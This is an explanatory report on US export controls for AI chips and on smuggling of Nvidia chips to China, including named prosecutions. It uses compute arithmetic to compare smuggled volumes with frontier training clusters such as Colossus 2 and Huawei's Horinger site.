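# Smuggled and gray-market AI chips compared with the size of frontier AI clusters

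## Export controls, illicit channels and how chips are counted

AI chip smuggling is the movement of advanced processors, mostly Nvidia designs, to buyers whom export controls bar from having them. The United States began restricting these sales in 2022, citing the military uses of advanced AI, and China has been the main destination for smuggled chips since then. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, maintained for years that there was no evidence of smuggling to China. In December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he did believe "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (The Standard, 2026). The main dispute is now whether enough smuggled chips could get through to build a cluster as large as those the leading laboratories use to train their models.

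### Chips, servers and clusters

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor used for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw 3D scenes in video games. Nvidia sells its chips to computer makers, who combine them with other firms' components into servers and sell the servers to data centers and cloud providers. A chip therefore usually passes through several companies before it reaches its user.

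A common server design holds eight chips on one module, so a count of such modules or servers must be multiplied by eight to get the number of chips. Reuters, in *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025), equated Nvidia's planned first shipment to China of 5,000 to 10,000 H200 modules with 40,000 to 80,000 chips. A cluster is a large number of servers connected by a fast network and working together on one job.

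Training is the job that most needs a cluster. It repeatedly runs an enormous body of data through the model, measures the model's errors and slightly adjusts its billions of numerical parameters. An H100, the Nvidia chip usually used as the yardstick, performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take 5 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 160 years, on a single H100, so engineers split the work over thousands of chips. The chips have to pool their results before each new adjustment, and a slow connection leaves all of them idle, so the speed of the connections matters nearly as much as the speed of each chip.

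Inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests, needs far fewer chips in one place than training does. The model has to fit into the memory of one server or a few, and one user's answer does not depend on another's, so an operator can spread the servers over many sites. In *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), the Institute for Progress expected inference to account for up to two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026. A company can use a few hundred smuggled chips in a rented room to serve a model or train a small one, but those chips are of little use for a frontier training run unless someone can combine them with many thousands more.

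### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, announced the first broad restrictions on October 7, 2022. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) quotes the agency's stated aim of limiting China's ability to build advanced military systems. The rules applied to chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic performance and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which nearly matched the arithmetic performance of the restricted A100 and H100 but had slower connections. They were legal for about a year. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses data from the research organization Epoch AI to estimate that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s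 in that time.

BIS closed this gap on October 17, 2023. It replaced the connection-speed criterion with "performance density", roughly a chip's computing power per unit of area, and extended the license requirements to 43 countries to stop transshipment, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). From November 17, exporters also needed a license to supply companies headquartered in China, wherever they took delivery.

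Nvidia's next design for the Chinese market was the H20, which had about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed and unusually fast memory. Chinese buyers took about 1.5 million of them before April 2025, when Washington imposed a license requirement on that chip too. The government lifted the ban about three months later, in July 2025, over the objections of John Moolenaar, the Republican who heads the House panel on China. He argued that regulators should compare the H20 with the best chip China can make in volume, not with the best American one, according to *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* (Tom's Hardware, 2025).

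The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licenses almost everywhere, but the Trump administration announced that May, days before the rule was due to take effect, that it would not enforce it. The announcement left some doubt about whether the older requirement for Chinese companies abroad still applied. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance that this requirement had never lapsed, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explained in *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026).

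The US had meanwhile loosened its policy on direct sales to China. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, with a 25% fee for the US government. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. According to the Institute for Progress, two of the conditions are that exports may not exceed half the volume that goes to US customers and that the applicant must certify that the exports will not make American buyers wait longer.

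The latest change is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since November 19, 2026. It formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the agency sees a higher risk of diversion (lawfully sold chips leaving their declared buyer or destination). Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the monthly reports on the shipments are in order. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chips for the United Arab Emirates now need a license too, except in transactions among preapproved companies.

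The rule requires a license to export or transfer advanced chips with "knowledge" that they are bound for a data center, anywhere in the world, that will give a "significant volume of computing power" to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It does not forbid these companies to rent computing power in overseas data centers. If a data center takes on such customers after receiving its chips, its owner or operator must obtain the license. Operators who already had such customers when the rule came out have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. BIS decides applications case by case. Systems that only produce recommendations for online shops or social media are exempt.

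The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) defines "significant" as more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), at a single data center or across several that share workloads. Access through an intermediary also counts. TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an H100 that is about 2,000 × 8, or 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing the news site TechCrunch. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips to serve a modest product without anyone applying for a license, but nothing close to a frontier cluster.

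### Four channels

Press coverage often conflates four ways Chinese companies obtain American computing power, which differ in who, if anyone, breaks the law.

Smuggling means moving a controlled chip to a destination or user without the license the exporting state requires. US law has prohibited this since the first controls of 2022, for whichever chips the rules covered at the time. The prohibition applies to reexports from third countries as well as to shipments from the United States. In Texas in 2025, federal investigators broke up a ring that allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels on shipments for China with the name of a fictitious company, according to The Korea Times article *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*.

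Countries along the route differ on whether diverting American chips also breaks their own laws. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required its own permit for high-performance American chips, including those in transit, as The Decoder reported in *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*. Singapore does not enforce American export controls, according to its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, but its authorities do investigate false declarations about where servers are going.

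Gray-market resale is open trade outside the maker's authorized channels, and it generally starts after smugglers have brought the chips into the country. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips entered China illicitly in one quarter of 2025, and that the Blackwell-generation B200 was the most popular model and the easiest to get. A dealer in Shenzhen who sells one does not break Chinese law merely because the US restricts its export. The sale may well violate American law, since US rules cover transfers within a foreign country, but that matters little to a seller who never leaves China and has no American business to lose.

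The third channel is remote access, in which the chips stay abroad and customers in China rent computing time on them. Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, is the center of this business. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data center capacity there, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. Until November 2026, a company in Singapore that had no Chinese parent could buy advanced chips for its data centers without a license and rent them to customers in China.

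Most of the industry thought that renting computing capacity to Chinese customers was legal. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export regulations, as the law firm WilmerHale points out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and had supported a bill in Congress that would have given it authority over such services. The agency now says that the 2023 ban on exports "for an entity" based in China covered rented computing all along. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) is openly sarcastic about this claim, which is hard to reconcile with a rule whose summary describes "new restrictions". The safest reading is that large-scale rental has clearly required a license since November 19, 2026, and that its status before then is contested. In either case, the supplier of the chips or the operator of the data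 center must obtain the license, not the Chinese customer.

Renting and smuggling are also harder to tell apart in practice than in principle. A cloud company that lawfully imports chips to rent them out can also divert them, and US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, of doing so.

The fourth channel, licensed sale, is legal for both sides as long as the exporter follows the license conditions. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 chips to Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million requested, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee records described in Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The chips were Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list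 of alleged Chinese military-backed companies.

These are approvals, and the number of chips delivered is much smaller. *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that by May about ten companies had clearance to buy the H200 but none had received any, and that in July a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. The Institute for Progress notes that Nvidia reportedly halted H200 production for China in early March because Beijing had not yet approved the imports. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. There is no public count of the chips that did arrive, and adding the full 879,000 to China's stock would count approvals as deliveries.

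### The H100-equivalent

A B200 can do much more computation than an H20, so counting chips alone is misleading. Quantities are usually converted to H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit that Epoch AI uses and ChinaTalk adopts. The H100e total is the number of chips multiplied by the ratio of one chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second to an H100's. "Dense" speeds exclude a shortcut that skips zeros and inflates the advertised speed. Epoch AI gives the B200 a ratio of about 2.5, so 1,000 B200s equal about 2,500 H100e. The ratios for the other chips below are inferred from ChinaTalk's totals, except the H200's, which is 1 because it performs these operations at the same speed as the H100.

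| Chip | H100e per chip | Position for buyers in China |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| Nvidia H800 | 1.0 | Restricted since October 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | License rule in April 2025, ban lifted in July 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 1.0 | Case-by-case licenses since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 2.5 | Too powerful for the January 2026 policy |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | Chinese product, outside the licensing system |

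If Nvidia and AMD had delivered every chip they were licensed to sell to China, the country would have gained roughly 880,000 H100 equivalents. That is nearly twice the 460,000 that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies had legally bought from foreign vendors since 2020.

H100-equivalents (H100e) measure only arithmetic speed, so they miss differences in memory and in the connections between chips. The H800 in the table scores the same as an H100 even though Nvidia deliberately slowed its connections to other chips, which makes it worse for training. The H20 counts as about a seventh of an H100, yet ChinaTalk considers it arguably the better chip for inference, where fast memory often matters more than arithmetic. The 1.5 million H20s in China therefore count as only 224,000 H100e, but they can probably serve far more users than 224,000 H100s could.

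Software is harder to quantify. Chinese companies prefer Nvidia chips partly because of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and ChinaTalk doubts that Huawei's chips perform as well in practice as their specifications suggest. An Ascend 910C may therefore be worth less than 0.77 of an H100 to the engineers who use it. The H100e unit also doesn't account for whether a chip still works or where it is. A cluster of ten thousand H100e in one building counts the same as ten thousand H100e spread across two hundred sites in lots of fifty.

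## The yardstick: Colossus 2, Huawei's Horinger site and the needs of a training run

Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest AI data center by computing capacity. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's combined rocket and AI company, owns the chips and shares them with the software firm Cursor and with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the site at 1,112,000 H100e, with 946 megawatts (MW) of IT power, the electricity available to the computing hardware.

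The chip numbers come from SpaceX's stock-market filing. Epoch AI matched them to satellite images and concluded that a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200s was running by October 2025, a second of 110,000 GB300s by April 2026, and at least 220,000 more GB300s by mid-June. (The GB200 and GB300 combine Blackwell GPUs with one of Nvidia's general-purpose processors.) The total is at least 440,000 chips, each equal to about 2.5 H100e. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 1.8 million H100e by February 2027.

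Huawei's AI data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, runs on the company's own Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100e. Land clearing began in October 2023, sixteen months earlier than in Memphis, but the first building, with 19,000 H100e, didn't open until June 2025. Two more buildings had opened by August 2026.

| | Colossus 2 | Huawei Horinger |
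|---|---|---|
| Chips | 440,000 GB200 and GB300 | Ascend 910B and 910C |
| Capacity | 1,112,000 H100e | 81,000 H100e |
| IT power | 946 MW | 170 MW |
| Capital cost | $35.8 billion | $6.4 billion |
| H100e per MW | about 1,180 | about 480 |

Horinger therefore has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the same figure Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives. But it has 18% of the electrical power, because Huawei's chips do much less computation per watt. Comparing Chinese and American sites in megawatts makes the Chinese ones look two or three times larger than they are. The number of chips at Horinger is uncertain. Reaching 81,000 H100e would take about 105,000 Huawei 910C chips at 0.77 H100e each, or more if much of the site uses the older, weaker 910B.

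China has at least one larger site than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts another campus in Inner Mongolia, which ByteDance may be using, at 123,000 H100e, also from Huawei chips. That is 11% of Colossus 2. The supply of Chinese chips limits how fast such sites can grow. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026.

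All these figures are estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The Colossus 2 figure is probably more accurate than that because it is based on disclosed chip numbers. For Horinger, Epoch AI had to estimate capacity from cooling equipment, chip availability and a reported rack occupancy of about 76%. Even if the true capacity were 1.4 times the estimate, Horinger would have only a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 2. According to the same ranking, the New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had overtaken Colossus 2 in power by November 2026, with about 1,037 MW.

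### How the target moved

Three years earlier, far fewer chips seemed enough to undermine the export controls. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Grunewald and Aird (2023) set the threshold for large-scale smuggling at more than 25,000 top chips a year. They acknowledged that this number was somewhat arbitrary and based it on an outside estimate that OpenAI had used about 25,000 A100s to train GPT-4. Meta had begun building a cluster of 16,000 A100s the year before, and the startup Inflection was planning one with 22,000 H100s, so a Chinese laboratory with 25,000 such chips would have been among the leaders.

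Grunewald and Aird estimated that Chinese buyers who seriously tried to smuggle advanced chips could obtain about 5,500 in 2025 if the US took no new countermeasures. Their 95% confidence interval ran from 150 to 200,000, and they gave about a 20% chance of more than 25,000. They expected 25,000 chips a year to sustain at least one Chinese laboratory for "the next five or so years". They knew training would need more computing power over that time, but thought smuggling could grow with it.

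The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The table compares 25,000 H100s with some of the record holders.

| Date | Largest site | H100e | 25,000 H100s as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1, Memphis | 100,000 | 25% |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1, Memphis | 200,000 | 13% |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater, Atlanta | 370,000 | 7% |
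| March 2026 | New Carlisle, Indiana | 690,000 | 4% |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,100,000 | 2% |

The table slightly understates the 2023 threshold, which applied to Nvidia's two latest generations of chips at any given time. A smuggler who brings in 25,000 B200s today delivers about 62,000 H100e, or nearly 6% of Colossus 2. In 2023, the same number of A100s would have equaled only 8,000 H100e. Better chips therefore offset some, but not most, of the growth in the largest sites. The threshold was also a number of chips per year, so a buyer who kept them all working could accumulate several years' supply.

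In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, as the first wave of H100s reached customers, the rate was roughly sixfold. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, which had not yet contributed to sales in the quarter ending in July.

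Doubling every seven months means growing about 3.3-fold per year, so the largest single sites have grown faster than the flow of new chips. A buyer of smuggled chips would have to more than triple his stock every year to keep it at a constant fraction of the largest site.

### How many chips a training run needs

The largest data center is a demanding standard, since nobody has to fill one to train a good model. The number of chips that a particular training run requires follows from a short formula:

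chips = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × utilization × seconds)

Total FLOP is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole run. Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed achieved in practice, which is always well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

The largest known training run is that of Grok 4, the model xAI released in July 2025, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 performs at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training. This is half the 8-bit speed that defines the H100e. Suppose the run takes 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, at 35% utilization. One H100 then completes

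9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.69 × 10²¹ operations,

and 5 × 10²⁶ divided by that number is about 186,000 chips. With B200s, at 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, it would take about 82,000. (The rounded ratio of 2.5 H100e per chip gives 74,000. It fits the slightly faster GB200 better than the B200 in an ordinary server.) A laboratory that did all its training in 8-bit arithmetic could halve these numbers if utilization held up, though the lower precision makes training harder to keep stable.

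The formula also reproduces the 2023 threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and an A100 has about 0.32 times the speed of an H100, so training it in 90 days at 35% utilization would take about 24,400 A100s. This checks only the arithmetic, because Epoch AI derived its GPT-4 figure from the hardware and the length of the run.

Time and utilization change the answer a great deal. The next table gives the number of H100s needed for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

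| Length of run | 20% utilization | 35% utilization | 50% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 325,000 | 186,000 | 130,000 |
| 180 days | 163,000 | 93,000 | 65,000 |
| 365 days | 80,000 | 46,000 | 32,000 |

The low column matters for anyone who builds a cluster from whatever hardware they can get. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% utilization for the main phase of training on H800s, with their slower connections, and no more than 20% for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from attempts at tasks. Chips of mixed types on an improvised network would probably have even lower utilization.

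Grok 4 may have needed fewer chips than the worked example suggests. Epoch AI separately estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, which corresponds to about 114,000 H100s for 90 days. Together with the total of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, this implies a utilization of 57%, which is high for 16-bit training. One of the two estimates may be inaccurate, or xAI may have done part of the training in 8-bit arithmetic. Both estimates are based on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI calls "often vague". The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than 110,000 to 190,000 H100s over three months.

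xAI had that many. OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2* describes the older Colossus 1 as having roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s, plus about 30,000 GB200s, on about 300 MW. The power is consistent with the formula. On Epoch AI's assumptions of 700 watts per chip, and about as much again for switches and other equipment, 186,000 H100s need some 264 MW before cooling.

At 35% utilization, and with every chip working on the run, Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's training in about 15 days. Horinger would take nearly seven months if its Ascend chips performed to specification. A cluster of 25,000 H100s would need 22 months.

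A laboratory can thus make up for a shortage of chips by training for longer, and 46,000 H100s, or about 20,000 B200s, would be enough to complete the run in a year. The main drawback is that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a laboratory that spent a year matching the largest run at the time it started would finish with a model trained on a fifth of the computation then used at the frontier. The model might still be very capable, since better methods get more out of the same computation.

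It is hard to say how far the frontier has moved since Grok 4, because there appears to be no public estimate of the training compute for any closed model released in 2026. Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP stops in mid-2025, and many of its estimates for closed models are inferred from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says in a note that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025.

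If training compute grew fivefold in the year after Grok 4, the largest run of mid-2026 would use 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take about 930,000 H100s on the assumptions of the worked example. Colossus 2 is just about large enough for that. When Epoch AI introduced its data center database in 2025, it projected that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100e if the trend held. But individual laboratories do not always follow the trend. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute in the final training of GPT-5 than in that of GPT-4.5, although it probably used more in developing GPT-5 overall, including experiments. The Grok 4 example is best treated as a minimum for the 2026 frontier, and the 930,000 figure as a guess.

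### Final run, research fleet and inference fleet

The calculations above cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. Before that run, a laboratory experiments at many scales, generates synthetic training data and trains models it never releases. Discussions of smuggling often compare a quantity of smuggled chips with either the final run alone, which understates what a frontier laboratory needs, or a company's entire stock of chips, which overstates what it takes to train one model.

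Denain and Wu found that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, about $500 million out of $5 billion. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. These shares measure spending and have wide margins of error, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

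If a 90-day run on 186,000 H100s used 9.6% of a laboratory's research computing for the year, the laboratory's research as a whole would need about 480,000 H100s running all year. At MiniMax's higher share, it would need about 200,000, few more than the run itself, because the laboratory can use the same chips for experiments before and after the final run.

A company that follows the frontier may need less research, because it can read what others publish, copy what evidently works and train on the outputs of better models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this last purpose. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that followers can skip experiments, but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu decline to draw a firm conclusion from three companies. If the idea is right, an imitator would get more out of smuggled chips than a pioneer would.

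A developer also needs chips for inference, and how many depends on how many people use the model and how heavily. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates from the company's prospectus that at most 27% of this went to serving paying customers. At least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. That looks like the reverse of the industry-wide split that the Institute for Progress expected, but the two are not strictly comparable. The 66% includes some inference, such as employees' use of Claude and the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, and Anthropic was short of chips and turned away some demand.

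Estimates of a company's whole fleet include chips used for both research and inference. Epoch AI tentatively estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e, Anthropic had 1 million or more, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. OpenAI had about 100,000 two years earlier. These fleets are spread over many sites, and the largest sites are often divided among several users, as Colossus 2 is. A Chinese company would need the computing power of 21 Horinger sites to match OpenAI's 2025 fleet, but only the chips for the final run and the largest experiments would have to share one fast network.

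## Small networks: Operation Gatekeeper, the Taiwan case and the brokers inside China

Most known smuggling schemes moved between a few dozen and a few thousand chips. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the 2023 forecast, told The Wire China that "quite a lot of people" smuggle opportunistically. He suggested that some of them run a legitimate trading company and then notice how profitable it is to buy GPUs for someone else.

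### Operation Gatekeeper

The Texas ring that allegedly relabeled Nvidia products is the best documented of these networks, partly because one member has pleaded guilty. In October 2025, Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area businessman, and his company, Hao Global, admitted smuggling. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export" at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them. The department announced the case, which it called Operation Gatekeeper, on the day President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China.

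Hsu bought the chips from the computer maker Lenovo and misled its compliance staff about the customers. Court documents do not indicate that Lenovo took part in the scheme. His first order, in October 2024, was for 60 H100 baseboards, for $10.8 million in total. A baseboard is the eight-chip module of a standard server, so this was about 480 chips at $22,500 each. They went through Singapore to Hong Kong, and the buyer was a company in Shenzhen.

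The second order was five times as large. In January 2025 Hsu paid a $1.5 million deposit on 300 baseboards carrying 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. The full order cost $55.6 million. The customer this time was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company. BIS agents detained the first 32 baseboards in Atlanta in February.

Hsu then began sending chips to warehouses in the New York area. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), sworn by a BIS agent against another member of the alleged ring, describes workers there sticking "Sandkyan" labels over Nvidia's name. Export paperwork described the goods as adapters. O'Neill alleges that Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in Brooklyn, hired and directed these workers.

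In May 2025, agents acting on information they had received removed the GPUs from a warehouse in New Jersey. The smugglers thought the GPUs had been stolen and offered $1 million for their return. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025) alleges that Benlin Yuan, who runs the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, helped arrange an inspection of the goods before the payment. An associate then wired the money to a government-controlled bank account. Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty and, as of March 2026, were awaiting a jury trial in Houston.

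### Why $160 million became 1,776 chips

Some press coverage counted the full value in the case as completed sales. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* reported that Hao Global sold $160 million worth of chips to Chinese businesses, though it also says the total of more than 7,000 chips includes attempted exports. According to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*, Hsu and his company bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth and paid $53 million.

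Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which compiles smuggling cases from indictments and investigative journalism, counts only 1,776 H100s from Hao Global. It describes them as "believed to have reached China, per the plea deal". Some may have been H200s, but that would not change the total in H100e.

| Stage | Value | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Bought or sought | $160.8 million | more than 7,000 |
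| Paid for | $53 million | about 2,300 |
| Believed to have reached China | about $41 million | 1,776 |

The 2,300 chips and the $41 million are based on a price of $23,000 per chip, the average across all orders. Most of the gap comes from chips that Hsu ordered or negotiated for but never paid for. Prosecutors can include these because American law also punishes attempts to export controlled goods. The remaining difference, about 500 chips, is roughly what one would expect from the seizures. The 32 baseboards in Atlanta alone would have held 256 chips.

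The figures don't match exactly. O'Neill puts Hao Global's purchases at $60 million or more, which is more than Hsu reportedly paid. Across the whole investigation, the government seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, far more than the roughly $12 million in orders that Hsu paid for but that apparently never arrived. Other suppliers may explain part of the difference. The Wire China reports that some of the pallets bound for the New Jersey warehouse came from a vendor in Massachusetts, and the complaints date the conspiracy to November 2023, almost a year before Hsu's first purchase. The figure of 1,776 chips therefore covers only one supplier, and the whole network may have delivered more.

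### Other American cases

Two other prosecutions involve similar or smaller quantities. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes charges against four people in the United States for conspiring to export Nvidia GPUs to China. Epoch AI counts 400 A100s in that case, or 126 H100e. The Justice Department has also charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a company near Los Angeles, over exports between October 2022 and July 2025. Epoch AI estimates those exports at about 1,600 H100e.

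A larger case followed in autumn 2026, when federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, also near Los Angeles. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of hardware to China through Malaysia and Singapore, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). One purchase order, for about $7.6 million, covered 27 servers with H100s. A co-conspirator allegedly emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone on to China.

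If each server held eight chips, that order contained 216 H100s at about $35,000 apiece. Complete servers cost more per chip than Hsu's baseboards because they include processors, memory and other parts. At $35,000 per chip, $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s. This is a rough guess because the charges also cover the older A100 and the hardware may have included other equipment. No court has yet tested the allegations.

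An indictment does not always mean that anyone obtained chips. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that the US charged three people with conspiring to send servers to China through a company in Thailand. Nvidia told CRN that the three failed its checks and received no GPUs from it.

### The Taiwan case

On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people over Super Micro servers containing Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip too powerful for the US to license for China. The defendants include an Nvidia manager and two people who had worked for Super Micro. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) instead reports eight defendants and describes several as senior managers at Taiwanese firms or the local branches of international ones.

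According to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), prosecutors say 74 servers reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, 16 directly and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. The authorities stopped another 56 before they left Taiwan. Some defendants allegedly set up a company in Japan, and some created fake websites to get around export restrictions.

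Neither figure is a count of chips, but B300 servers commonly hold eight GPUs, so 74 servers would hold 592 chips, or about 1,480 H100e at the ratio of 2.5 used for other Blackwell chips. The 56 servers that stayed in Taiwan would have added 1,120 H100e.

The case also shows some of the checks a smuggler has to pass. According to the prosecutors' document, company staff must visit the customer's site for any purchase of more than eight high-end AI servers. The prosecutors call the Nvidia manager, identified only as Chang, the "key figure" responsible for approving the release of the chips. If they are right, the checks failed because someone responsible for them was involved. Super Micro says its own cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees.

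AFP's *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026) explains that exporting the servers to China was not in itself a crime in Taiwan. Prosecutors instead charged eight of the nine defendants with breach of trust and forging documents, and three with embezzlement. They want prison terms of up to five years for seven defendants and lighter sentences for two who confessed.

### Universities and research institutes

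Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, according to procurement records reviewed by C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks. They paid $1.7 million, or about $30,000 per chip. They bought the chips as part of much larger contracts, through companies without Nvidia credentials. Most of the institutions have ties to the Chinese government and the defense industry.

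Fifty-six chips would fill seven ordinary servers. C4ADS considers its findings an undercount because it reviewed only about six months of government records and counted only chips named in them. A university that bought a "computing platform" without specifying the chips would not appear, nor would private companies, which don't have to publish their purchases.

C4ADS also used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each. That is close to the price of an H100 server in the Earthmade order, so a typical shipment may have been no more than one server.

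### The market inside China

Once the chips are in China, dealers can sell them openly. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces and contacted 25 of them, according to Epoch AI's summary. Many had dozens of chips a month. The New York Times reported in August 2024 that nearly 100 stores claimed to sell restricted chips, and its reporter spoke to 11. Epoch AI uses such vendor counts in its estimate of nationwide smuggling. The counts are now more than two years old, and a dealer who advertises a chip may not have it in stock.

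These businesses range in size from a few chips to thousands. Epoch AI's list of cases includes a college student with six chips and a Shenzhen merchant with 60 A100s. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. A broker who calls himself William arranged a $120 million purchase for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances, which Epoch AI counts as 2,400 chips. The order was large enough to require an on-site inspection by Nvidia. Epoch AI attributes 4,800 chips, worth about $230 million on resale, to another broker, known as Mike.

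William's and Mike's chips therefore sold for about $50,000 each. Epoch AI estimates that resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charges, which leaves a middleman a large margin even after bribes, freight and occasional lost shipments. The prices and quantities come largely from the brokers, who have a reason to exaggerate their business to potential customers.

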